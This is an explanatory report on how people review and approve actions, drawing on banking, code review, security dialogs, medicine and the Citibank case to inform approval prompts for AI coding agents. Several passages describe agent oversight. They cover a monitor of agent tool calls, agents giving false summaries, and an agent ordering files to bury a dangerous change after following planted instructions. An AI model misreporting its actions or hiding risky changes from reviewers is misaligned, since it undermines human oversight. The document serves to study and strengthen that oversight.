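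The summaries in the experiment were also correct, which software can't guarantee in practice. The researchers built a monitor that tracks which files an agent used to make others, relying on recorded tool calls rather than the agent's own account. Of 120 unsafe actions, it identified 107 as violations, missed seven and marked six as undetermined. It detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations when the record was complete, but only 51 when part of it was missing. A reviewer who trusts the summary may approve an action that the monitor has wrongly described as harmless. The researchers propose testing this with deliberately false summaries. An agent's explanations of its own actions raise further problems, covered in "Whether reviewers use the reasoning they are shown".

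### Checking the details of a payment

A bank transfer is much easier to describe than a shell command, because the amount and payee usually determine its effect. Under EU payment rules, with some exemptions, a bank must show customers the amount and payee when they authorise an online payment. The authorisation code must also be specific to that amount and payee, so it becomes invalid if either one changes.

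This works only if customers compare the details with what they meant to pay. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (2008), by AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, tested whether they do. Participants played customers of a simulated bank. For each transfer, the bank texted them the account number and a code, which they had to enter on its website to approve the payment. In some transfers, the researchers changed the account number, as malicious software on the customer's computer might.

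In *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010), 21% of attacks succeeded when half of the account number's digits were different, and 61% succeeded when only one digit in eight was different. Participants had to open the message to get the code, so those who missed the change had the account number in front of them. Alzomai and colleagues point out that international account numbers, which can have about 30 characters, are even harder to check.

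Alhanahnah and Chadwick (2016), in *Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs*, say that 92 people took part in that experiment. They also tested a simulated device that read the details aloud. Seven of ten students missed a one-digit change when the device only displayed the details, and four missed one when it also spoke them. All ten used the silent version first, so practice may explain some of the difference.

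Alhanahnah and Chadwick then ran a larger online trial, in which 12% of people with the silent device and 33% with the speaking one noticed a change. Real customers would probably notice more often, because the trial paid participants for finishing and many seem to have approved everything without looking. The researchers excluded people who refused all five payments, but could not identify those who accepted all five without checking.

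Careful checking can fail too if the customer checks against the wrong source. Haupert and Gabert (2019), in *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, asked 100 online banking customers to pay two invoices, using the same authorisation method as at their own bank. In the second payment, the researchers secretly replaced the account number and also showed the false number on the confirmation page. Many participants compared their authorisation device with that page instead of the invoice. The two matched because both showed the fraudulent payment. Most participants did not check at all.

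A developer can make the same mistake with a coding agent. If the agent has misunderstood which database to delete, its explanation and command may name the same wrong database. Because the two would match, the developer might catch the error only by comparing the command with something else, such as the original request.

The newer evidence on payments is thin. In a bachelor's thesis, Kiakolaie (2024) tested a defence against overlay attacks, in which malicious software puts a false screen over a banking app. On average, older participants detected fewer attacks, and participants complained about the mental effort.

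Another approach is to have customers enter the important details themselves. Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen (2016), in *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data*, argue that asking users to verify details makes the users an unnecessary weak point. Alhanahnah and Chadwick describe a device, used by German banks, into which the customer types some of the payment details. The device uses these details to calculate the code. If the bank has received different details, the code doesn't match and the bank cancels the payment.

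With a device like this, typing errors block legitimate payments, but a customer who overlooks a changed digit no longer approves a theft. The customer still has to copy the details from the invoice, because copying them from a falsified confirmation page will produce a valid code for the fraudulent payment.

Payment prompts can also be too vague to check. heise online's *Banks vs. phishing*, an opinion piece, argues that customers can't be expected to understand a message such as "2FA customer authentication". It suggests asking whether they want to log in to their online banking and, where necessary, showing the device and its location. Vague prompts may also cause false rejections. heise online's *Digital payment transactions* reports that in a German consumer survey, people often mistook legitimate requests for suspicious ones, partly because the process was unclear.

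Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number and warn the customer if it doesn't. Software now does this tedious comparison instead of the customer, which should expose many replaced account numbers. A similar check would not have stopped the invoice file, because the auditor was the right recipient and the problem was in the attachment.

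Cryptocurrency transactions lack even the simple description that a bank transfer has. Users approve a transaction by signing it with a secret key, and they usually have no bank that can reverse a mistake. According to *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026), wallets often display technically valid data that reveals little about the transaction's purpose or consequences. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that users often assume they can reverse a transaction.

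The display can also be wrong about what the user is signing. In February 2025, thieves stole cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit after its staff signed a transaction that did not match the one on their screens.

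## How the order and placement of on-screen controls affect attention

Two approval prompts with the same facts can lead to different decisions, because layout affects which fact a reviewer sees first, whether they have to scroll to see the rest, and how much work each answer takes. Researchers have measured some of these effects in code review and in security dialogs.

### What comes first and what needs scrolling

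Most code review tools, including GitHub, list the changed files alphabetically. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether a file's place in the list affects the defects that reviewers find. In their experiment, 106 people reviewed a change to five Java files of 44 to 63 lines each. Two of the files contained a defect, which the participants did not know:

- **Corner case**: the code should have given a discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but it left out level 2.
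- **Missing break**: a missing statement made the program double the shipping cost for orders to the UK.

One defective file came first and the other last, and the researchers swapped them for about half of the participants.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

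Only the 25-point difference for the corner case is statistically significant. But the 95% range for the missing break runs from about 10 points in favour of the last position to 28 points in favour of the first, so its true effect could be just as large.

The result is clearer when the two defects are combined. Each participant had one defect in the first file and one in the last, and 50 participants found exactly one of them. Of those, 34 found the defect in the first file and 16 found the one in the last. A split at least that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time if position made no difference.

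Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1 minutes. About three quarters said afterwards that position had not affected whether they found the defects.

In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) looked for the same effect in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. They counted a defect as missed if the next pull request to change the file fixed a bug in it. The share of files with a missed defect rose from 56.7% for those listed first to 61.5% for those listed 30th.

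This difference is small, and position may not be the cause. Only very large pull requests have a 30th file, so the comparison mixes small changes with large ones. Alphabetical order can also put different kinds of file at the top and the bottom. The measure may also be unreliable. The share was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35.1% for those with exactly ten, and above 59% for those with 20 or more. Reviewers' attention is unlikely to explain such a large dip at ten files.

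Rahman and colleagues also found that each additional file in a pull request reduced the odds that any given file received a comment by 8.7%. If that rate holds, ten more files would reduce the odds by 60%. Comments are only a rough guide to attention, since a reviewer may read a file closely and have nothing to say.

A prompt that asks for approval of several commands or file changes also lists them in some order. It is usually much shorter than five files of code, so reviewers are less likely to tire before the end. But they may never see lines below the visible part of the window. Listing deletions and other irreversible actions first would be an easy precaution.

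The order of items shown to a reviewer shouldn't depend on what the agent writes. Fregnan and colleagues moved files up and down the list by renaming them. An AI agent also names the files it creates, so in an alphabetical list it can push a dangerous change to the bottom, either by accident or because it followed planted instructions.

Some designers might instead disable the "Approve" button until the reviewer has scrolled to the end. This would ensure that the whole request had appeared on screen, but not that the reviewer had read it. In the code review experiment, participants missed 60% of the defects in the last file even though it was on their screens for about six minutes.

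### Drawing attention to the decisive field

Even when a prompt fits on the screen, one detail may matter far more than the rest. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, compared ways of drawing attention to such a detail. They paid 2,277 online workers who believed they were evaluating games on three websites. The researchers secretly ran the third site, which supposedly needed a Microsoft plug-in and showed what looked like a Windows installation dialog. The dialog listed the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some participants and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others.

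The researchers tested 12 versions of the dialog, including these six:

- **Plain**: the publisher's name appeared as ordinary text.
- **Coloured**: the name appeared in yellow on black, following a standard for warning signs.
- **Pop-up**: a second window asked the participant to look at the name.
- **Highlight and delay**: a yellow highlight moved from the install option to the name, and participants had to wait five seconds before they could install.
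- **Swipe**: participants had to move the mouse across the name before installing.
- **Retype**: participants had to type the name before installing, and could not paste it.

Participants could cancel immediately in every version. The last column of the table shows how many installed the suspicious software and then failed to pick its publisher from a list.

| Design | Refused the suspicious publisher | Refused the genuine publisher | Installed from the suspicious publisher and could not identify it |
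|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 39% | 37% | 51% |
| Coloured | 61% | 35% | 32% |
| Pop-up | 45% | 32% | 46% |
| Highlight and delay | 69% | 40% | 15% |
| Swipe | 64% | 44% | 26% |
| Retype | 68% | 40% | 8% |

Participants with the plain dialog refused the suspicious and genuine publishers almost equally often. Having to retype the publisher's name raised the refusal rate by 29 percentage points for the suspicious publisher, but by only about 4 for the genuine one. Retyping therefore mostly helped participants tell the two apart, rather than making them generally reluctant to install. Some participants may have refused the genuine publisher because they didn't want the plug-in, so those refusals weren't necessarily mistakes.

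However, 31 of the 96 people who had to retype the suspicious name did so and installed the software. Afterwards, 23 of them correctly identified the publisher, so they had probably read the name and gone ahead anyway. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the errors in the name often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. The other 8 failed to identify the name they had typed, so people can apparently copy a word without noticing that something is wrong with it.

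Another version changed only the text and its placement. In the plain dialog, the install option included a warning that the publisher would get complete control of the computer. This version shortened the option to "install the software" and moved the warning to a line below the publisher's name. Refusals of the suspicious publisher rose from 39% to 52%, while refusals of the genuine one fell from 37% to 23%.

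That is a large improvement for a change that adds no work. But the researchers counted it among the weaker designs and left it out of their later experiments. Because they tested 12 versions, one good result could also be luck. The test would be worth repeating with agent prompts, where designers can easily shorten a button's label and put the consequence next to the command.

### Which designs survive repetition

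The participants in the plug-in experiment saw the dialog only once. To test the effect of repetition, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues paid 872 other people to answer the same dialog as many times as they could in five minutes. At first, a status field showed only how many dialogs the person had answered, and "Yes" was the only available answer. Halfway through, the field changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish early.

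| Design | Followed the new instruction the first time it appeared |
|---|---|
| Plain | 14% |
| Coloured | 15% |
| Highlight and delay | 59% |
| Swipe | 58% |
| Retype | 74% |

With the plain dialog, 61% never followed the instruction, although it kept appearing and eventually changed to capital letters. People with the plain and coloured dialogs could answer faster, so they saw more dialogs before the change. But when the researchers stopped the repetition after 22 dialogs, about as many as people with the slower designs saw, the rates were still only 13% and 20%.

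Colour seems to help mainly when it is new. It raised the catch rate by 22 points among people who saw the installation dialog once, but made almost no difference among people who had seen the same colours many times. The two experiments used different tasks, so it is uncertain how much the effect declines with repetition.

The slower designs may have worked better partly because they were annoying. People who had to keep retyping a sentence had a good reason to look for a way out, and the new instruction offered one. The "No" button also became available at the same moment, which may have caught their eye. A dangerous command doesn't offer a developer a way out of a tedious task or make a new button available.

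*Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment and added groups who saw only a few dialogs before the change. With the plain dialog, people who had seen many repetitions were about a third as likely to respond to the change as people who had seen few. Repetition also reduced the response rate for some of the designs meant to attract attention, but not for the two designs that made people interact with the changing text.

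A likely reason is that people have to read the current text to copy it, whereas a delay ends whether or not they look. If so, a confirmation that always asks for the same word, such as "DELETE", should lose its effect over time, as a plain button does, because people can learn to type it automatically. Asking for the name of the database would be better, because the name changes with the request.

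Both experiments fit the repetition into a few minutes, so they can't show whether retyping still works after a year of daily prompts. They also relied on the designer knowing which field would matter. For an agent's command, the important detail might be the target in one request, an option in the next, and where a file came from in a third. In the case of the old branches, the user could have typed every branch name correctly without learning that a colleague still needed one.

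Interaction also takes time. The median first swipe took 37 seconds, including the instructions, but the time fell below five seconds with practice. The researchers estimated the lasting delay at 3 to 4 seconds per dialog, or less than three minutes a day for a developer who answers 40 prompts. Retyping took longest. It would be impractical for a long shell command, but it suits requests where a short name identifies what the user would lose.

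### Delays before approval

A delay removes the reward for clicking quickly, so it might encourage people to read while they wait, but they might also look away or give up on the request. The plug-in experiment tested the moving highlight with and without a five-second delay. Adding the delay raised refusals of the suspicious publisher from 57% to 69% and of the genuine one from 30% to 40%. These nearly equal increases suggest that the delay made people less willing to install anything but did little to help them tell the publishers apart.

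In a second experiment with the same cover story, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had a game ask for extra permissions. Some participants saw a request to store a website cookie, and others a request for access to all the files on their computer.

| Design | Refused access to all files | Refused the cookie |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 49% | 43% |
| Highlight and 5-second delay | 73% | 64% |
| Highlight and 10-second delay | 81% | 76% |
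| Retype | 93% | 77% |

Doubling the delay raised refusals of the dangerous request by 8 percentage points and refusals of the harmless one by about 13. Retyping looks better than the ten-second delay, with a catch rate 12 points higher and almost the same rate of false rejections. However, each group with an added feature had only 28 to 37 people, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Participants also refused the cookie much more often than the genuine plug-in, perhaps because they saw no reason for a game to ask for "upgraded permissions".

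Delays did better after repetition, when 59% of people given both the highlight and the delay noticed the new instruction. But that experiment did not include the highlight without a delay, so either feature could have been responsible.

A developer with an agent running has more to do during a delay than someone waiting to play a game. Five seconds is long enough to switch to another window, and the developer could return to the prompt knowing less about the request than before. The delay also applies equally to harmless requests. At 40 prompts a day, it would take more than three minutes, about as long as swiping, without requiring anyone to look at the command.

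### Preselected answers and "don't ask again"

The dialog experiments did not vary which answer was preselected, so they don't show how much preselection matters. If "Approve" is preselected and the Enter key confirms it, a developer who is typing when the prompt appears can approve the request by accident. Other developers may learn to press Enter as soon as they see the prompt.

Preselecting "Refuse" would turn these accidental approvals into accidental refusals. Suppose a reviewer answers 30% of prompts by pressing Enter without reading, and 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. Changing the preselected answer from "Approve" to "Refuse" would, on average, stop 3 more dangerous requests but also refuse 297 safe ones. The reviewer still wouldn't know which requests were dangerous, and after a few interruptions would probably learn to select "Approve" by reflex.

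When a prompt is rare and the action is irreversible, preselecting neither answer is a reasonable compromise, because pressing Enter then does nothing and the reviewer has to choose. A mistaken approval does more harm here than a mistaken refusal, since the agent can ask again after a refusal but nobody can restore the only copy of a deleted file.

Keeping the buttons in the same place also lets people click before reading. Swapping them at random would interrupt that habit, but a reviewer who spots a dangerous command might approve it by mistake when clicking where the refuse button usually is. A product team could find out which effect is larger by randomly assigning layouts to users and planting requests that should be refused, as long as the team also counted refusals of ordinary requests.

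A "don't ask again" option next to "Approve" makes a careless click riskier, because a user who chooses it without reading approves every later command of the same class as well as the current one. The Codex prompt that Zhong and colleagues recorded, for instance, offered permanent approval of a file-editing command when the task was to replace one word.

An "always allow" option could also undo the benefit of the slower designs. In the dialog experiments, participants could not tick a box to avoid future swiping or typing. If a coding agent made users type the target before each approval but let them choose "always allow" with one click, the easiest way to avoid typing would be to stop the prompts, and the catch rate for that class of action would be zero. It makes more sense to require typed confirmation for "always allow", or to move that option to a settings page, where users are not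 in the middle of a task.

### When refusing takes more work than approving

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues designed dialogs that made approval harder and left refusal easy. Some real approval steps make refusal harder instead. Judges in Utah, for example, have to give a reason for denying a warrant but not for approving one.

The extra work could lead a busy judge to approve a doubtful application. The Utah data can't show whether it does, because every judge worked under the same rule.

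A small calculation shows how much a difference in effort could matter. Let *p* be the probability that a request is dangerous, *M* the cost of a miss to the reviewer, *F* the cost of a false rejection and *e* the extra effort of refusing. The reviewer pays *e* for every refusal, right or wrong, so refusing is worthwhile for them when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F* + *e*, which means *p* > (*F* + *e*) / (*M* + *F*).

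If approving a dangerous request would lose the reviewer 100 minutes and refusing a safe one would lose them one minute, they should refuse any request with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If they must also spend two minutes writing a reason for each refusal, the threshold rises to about 3%. They would then approve a request with a 2% chance of being dangerous, even after reading it and noticing the risk.

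Written reasons for refusals are still useful. A police officer can use them to supply what was missing from an application, and an agent can use them to choose a different action. A form can collect these reasons with less effort from the reviewer by offering a few common ones to click on, or by letting the reviewer refuse first and explain later. Asking for a reason for every decision would also make approving and refusing take equal effort, but reviewers approve nearly everything, so almost all of the extra writing would be about approvals.

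### Asking reviewers to state their grounds

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose asking reviewers for a written answer before they approve an action, but only at high-stakes moments. The question might be "what evidence would change your mind?" or one about the assumption behind the approval. Mitchell and colleagues call such questions reasoning probes and argue that these help maintain critical thinking, which they believe declines when people use AI systems for long periods.

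This position paper does not test the probes or estimate how long they would take. It presents them as one of many measures that should work together, including enforced breaks, planted errors and rewards for careful review.

The time cost is easy to estimate roughly. Typing a 20-word answer at 40 words per minute takes 30 seconds, without counting the time to think of it. For all 40 of a developer's daily prompts, that comes to 20 minutes. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many more dangerous requests the question helps people catch. If an answer takes *t* minutes, a share *p* of the requests are dangerous and each miss costs *M* minutes, the catch rate has to rise by at least

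*t* / (*pM*).

| Requests that trigger the question | Share that are dangerous | Cost of a miss | Rise in catch rate needed to justify 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 minutes | 50 percentage points |
| All requests | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 minutes | 5 points |
| High-risk requests only | 1 in 100 | 10,000 minutes | 0.5 points |

The formula leaves out any change in false rejections, but it still supports asking the question only for a few serious requests. This approach also requires software to identify those requests, which is hard when a command looks routine but deletes something.

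Reviewers may also stop thinking about their answers. Retyping stayed effective with repetition in the dialog experiments, where the software could check what people typed against the text on the screen. Software can't check a free-text answer this way, so a reviewer could paste "looks fine" into every box or have a language model write the answer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. And someone who has already decided to approve may use the question to justify that decision. A separate proposal in the paper, covered in the next section, avoids this by having people record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation.

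Unlike retyping, a question about assumptions can still lead users to write down a specific claim that they can check. Someone about to delete the old branches might answer that nobody is using them any more. The prompt does not show whether that is true, but the user can ask a colleague before approving the command.

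## Whether the person judges before or after another check

An approval prompt shows reviewers the agent's proposed action before they have formed their own answer. Mitchell and colleagues also propose reversing that order. In the example of the old branches, the user would first list the ones to delete, and the software would then show how the agent's list differs. Earlier experiments have compared the two orders.

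### Radiologists who saw the AI's findings first or second

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI tool estimated the likelihood of each finding and flagged the likely ones. Eleven radiologists saw this output with the X-ray. The other eight had to enter a provisional diagnosis first and could change it after seeing the output.

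| | AI output shown at the start | AI output shown after a provisional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that radiologists marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which radiologists called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The two accuracy rows cover only findings on which radiologists rarely disagree. Overall accuracy was 91% for those who saw the output at the start and 90% for those who judged first. But overall accuracy is a weak measure here because only 7% of the possible findings were present, so someone who marked them all as absent would have scored 93%.

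Radiologists who saw the output at the start agreed with it more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. This gained them 2 points of accuracy in one case and cost them 4 in the other. If the AI is right with probability *a*, showing its output at the start therefore changes accuracy by

2*a* − 4(1 − *a*) points,

which is positive when *a* is above two thirds. This AI was right about 94% of the time, so showing its output first would produce slightly more correct answers. Judging first would be better only if the mistakes it prevents were about eight times as costly as the ones it adds. With so few radiologists, differences of 2 and 4 points could be due to chance, so this is only an illustration. But a dangerous request is a case where the agent is wrong, and wrongly approving an irreversible action can easily cost more than eight times as much as an unnecessary refusal.

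The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. Entering a provisional diagnosis seems to have protected them from the AI's mistakes partly by making them ignore the AI.

The extra step did not clearly slow people down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but individual averages ranged from about one minute to more than six, so a study of this size could have missed a substantial difference.

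Order also mattered less for findings that needed immediate care. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists agreed with it in 67% of their answers if they saw the flag first and 65% if they judged first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues, who ran this analysis only after seeing the main results, suggest that radiologists put more effort into the urgent findings. Developers may not know when to do the same, because a command that deletes something can look routine.

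### Delaying or withholding advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an online experiment with 199 people that tested three ways of making people think before they follow advice. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested an answer with an explanation and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to choose an answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

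| Share who chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion delayed or withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately did far worse than people without any AI. Delaying or withholding the suggestion reduced this loss in performance by less than half. The explanations did not prevent the loss either (see "Whether reviewers use the reasoning they are shown").

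The two rows also imply that people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately did better when the AI was right. It was right on three quarters of the questions, so they must have answered about 72% of those correctly, compared with about 67% for the others. As with the radiologists, reducing people's reliance on bad advice also reduced their use of good advice.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three designs, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. But a 30-second wait on every prompt would take far more of a developer's time than clicking a button, which takes about a second.

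Users rated the three designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked the designs slightly less, though those differences were not statistically significant. Participants who reported higher trust and preference tended to perform worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses its approval screen by user satisfaction could therefore choose the one with which reviewers approve the most mistakes.

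The researchers recruited 260 people but excluded 49 from the analysis for repeatedly choosing ingredients that were not on the plate. The excluded people probably resemble reviewers who click through prompts, so the study provides little evidence about whether deciding first would help such reviewers. Someone who doesn't look at the meal can also enter a meaningless first answer.

### How strongly a wrong verdict influences experts

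*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image appeared beside a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

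| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the two columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so it overstates the harm. The radiologists also saw every suggestion before they gave a rating, so the experiment can't show how much judging first would have helped.

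A small 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, isolates the harm better because the same readers rated the same brain scans with and without AI. Among scans where the AI wrongly reported an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable without AI but only 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The study had only nine readers, so it is weak evidence that long experience gives complete protection, especially since the very experienced mammogram readers were clearly affected.

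The readings without AI matter because people also make mistakes on their own. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with residents in breast imaging, counted automation bias whenever an answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. That count includes residents who would have given the same wrong answer unaided. In the aneurysm study, inexperienced readers found something suspicious in 11 of the 30 scans without AI and in 23 with it. Attributing all 23 to the AI, rather than the increase of 12, would nearly double its apparent effect.

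Approval software can create the same problem if it checks a request before the person does and displays its verdict. A green "low risk" label is useful when it is right, but a reviewer who sees it first may not look for reasons to disagree. Hiding the label until the reviewer has decided would keep the two judgements separate, but it would add a second step whenever they disagree. The section "Which actions are put to a person at all" covers systems that use the software's verdict to decide whether a person sees the request.

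### What a second approver can add

Many organisations add a second person instead. If two reviewers each miss a share *m* of dangerous requests, and their misses are independent, both will miss a share *m*² of them. In Anthropic's planted-command trial ("How often reviewers stop a dangerous request"), *m* was 0.864, so two such reviewers would together catch about 25%. It would take 16 independent reviewers to exceed the 89% that the automated reviewer caught.

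The second approver also adds false rejections. If each reviewer refuses 3% of safe requests independently, the pair refuses 5.9%.

In practice, the misses are rarely independent. If ρ is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses, the share that both miss is

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

At ρ = 0, this equals the 75% above. At ρ = 1, the second reviewer catches nothing that the first one missed.

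One cause of correlation is shared information. Suppose that half of all dangerous requests look harmless on the prompt, so nobody can recognise them. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of all dangerous requests therefore catches 27.2% of the recognisable half, and two such reviewers together would catch 47% of that half. That is 23.5% of all dangerous requests, and adding more reviewers could never raise the total above 50%.

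Relying on the other reviewer can do more damage. The second reviewer may approve because the first one did, and the first may read less carefully because somebody else will check.

| Assumption | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 13.6% |
| Two independent reviewers | 25.4% |
| Two reviewers, but half of dangerous requests look harmless | 23.5% |
| Second reviewer judges only half of what the first approves and waves the rest through | 19.5% |
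| Each reviewer catches half as many because of the other | 13.1% |

In the last row, two people do slightly worse than one, at twice the cost.

An aviation experiment suggests that such losses can be large. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) had students do a simulated flight task alone or in crews of two. An automated aid sometimes failed to report a problem or gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted. Crews missed the unreported problems and followed the wrong instructions as often as people working alone. If the two members had watched the instruments independently, crews should have made fewer errors. Either both members tended to miss the same events, or each watched less closely because the other was there. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed problems.

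### Double-checking medication

Hospitals commonly require two nurses to check high-risk drugs before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the right drug and dose from the prescription without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by saying "This is 5 milligrams of morphine, right?" *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 systematic review, warns that a record of a completed double-check doesn't show that the check was independent.

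Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, measured how often this happens. Observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. For the 3,563 doses that required a double-check, the nurses did the following:

| Type of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
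| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Where the hospital required double-checking, it made no significant difference to errors. The odds of an error with a double-check were 0.89 times the odds without one (95% range 0.65 to 1.21). This is mainly evidence about primed checks, because there were only 36 independent checks, too few to assess.

Nurses also chose to double-check 416 doses when the rules did not require it, and the odds of an error were lower for those doses (odds ratio 0.71, with a range of 0.54 to 0.95). People may check more attentively when they ask for a check themselves, perhaps because something seems odd. But the nurses who asked may also have been more careful in general.

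The checks took 6.4 minutes each on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. If that difference were real and held in the children's hospital, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking. This could be worthwhile for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose, but probably not for a vitamin. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that so small an effect mattered clinically.

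Other studies do not settle whether double-checking works. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found a 30% lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking, but cites a systematic review that found the evidence insufficient. Most of the comparisons in that review did not establish whether the checks were independent.

*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, shows that simple comparisons can mislead. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked every drug. But units with no second check had 1.65 times the odds, a difference that could easily be chance. If more double-checking were the reason for fewer errors, units with no second check should have had the highest odds. Units that count their errors carefully may also report more of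 them.

Simulations show more directly how the checks fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, the double-check could have stopped 29 errors, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong but did not recognise the error. In the other 15, the check did not include that step. Resuscitation leaves little time for checks, but staff also skipped steps in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 simulation of giving an opioid. They performed a median of one of the seven items on the double-check list. Only 48% checked the dose, which was the item checked most often.

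An approval step that shows the second reviewer the first reviewer's decision is a primed check. The software could make the check independent by hiding that decision and having the second reviewer start from the original task. For a database deletion, the second reviewer would look up which database is obsolete and enter its name, and the software would compare the two reviewers' answers.

### Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders

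On 11 August 2020 Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but it sent them nearly $900 million, most of it the bank's own money. Three people had handled the payment under what the bank called "six-eye" review. A federal trial court described what happened in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021).

Citibank's software could make this interest payment only by treating the whole loan as repaid. To keep the principal (the sum originally lent) inside the bank, staff had to use three fields to redirect it to an internal account. A contractor's employee entered the payment and used only one of them. A second contractor employee checked the entry, and a Citibank manager gave final approval, writing that the principal was going to the internal account. All three believed one field was enough.

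The software warned that funds would leave the bank. But the interest was supposed to leave the bank, and the warning did not state the amount.

The reviewers looked at the relevant setting but misunderstood what it did, so careless reading is not the main explanation. Because they shared a mistaken belief, their misses were almost perfectly correlated, and a fourth person with that belief would probably have approved the payment too. A different kind of check, such as software that compared the total leaving the bank with the $7.8 million due, would have had a better chance of catching the error.

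The bank noticed the error the next day. Some lenders returned the money, but others refused to give back about $500 million, and the trial court ruled that they could keep it. An appeals court overturned that ruling in 2022. A bank transfer is often reversible in principle, but recovering this money took a two-year legal fight.

### Senior sign-off at Amazon

In March 2026, after a series of outages on Amazon's retail website, the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted code changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relays the Financial Times' account of an internal briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes" among other factors.

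Amazon disputes this. It told Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. In a statement on its website, Amazon says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false, that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved the tool, an engineer followed bad advice that it had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

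NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a somewhat different rule. For 90 days, engineers would need two reviews before changing any of 335 critical retail systems, and would have to document the changes. This report and Amazon's denial could both be true, since the rule would apply to changes in general rather than to engineers who use AI. It is still disputed whether Amazon ever adopted the sign-off rule as first reported.

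There is no good evidence that either rule reduced outages. Fewer outages after March would not show that the rules worked, because Amazon was responding to an unusually bad period. Fortune (2026) reports four high-severity incidents in a single week, and a week that bad is likely to be followed by better ones whatever the company does. The 90-day rule also combined extra review with extra documentation, so any improvement could have come from either. Amazon could learn more by introducing the second review on randomly chosen systems first and comparing their outages and delays with those of the other systems.

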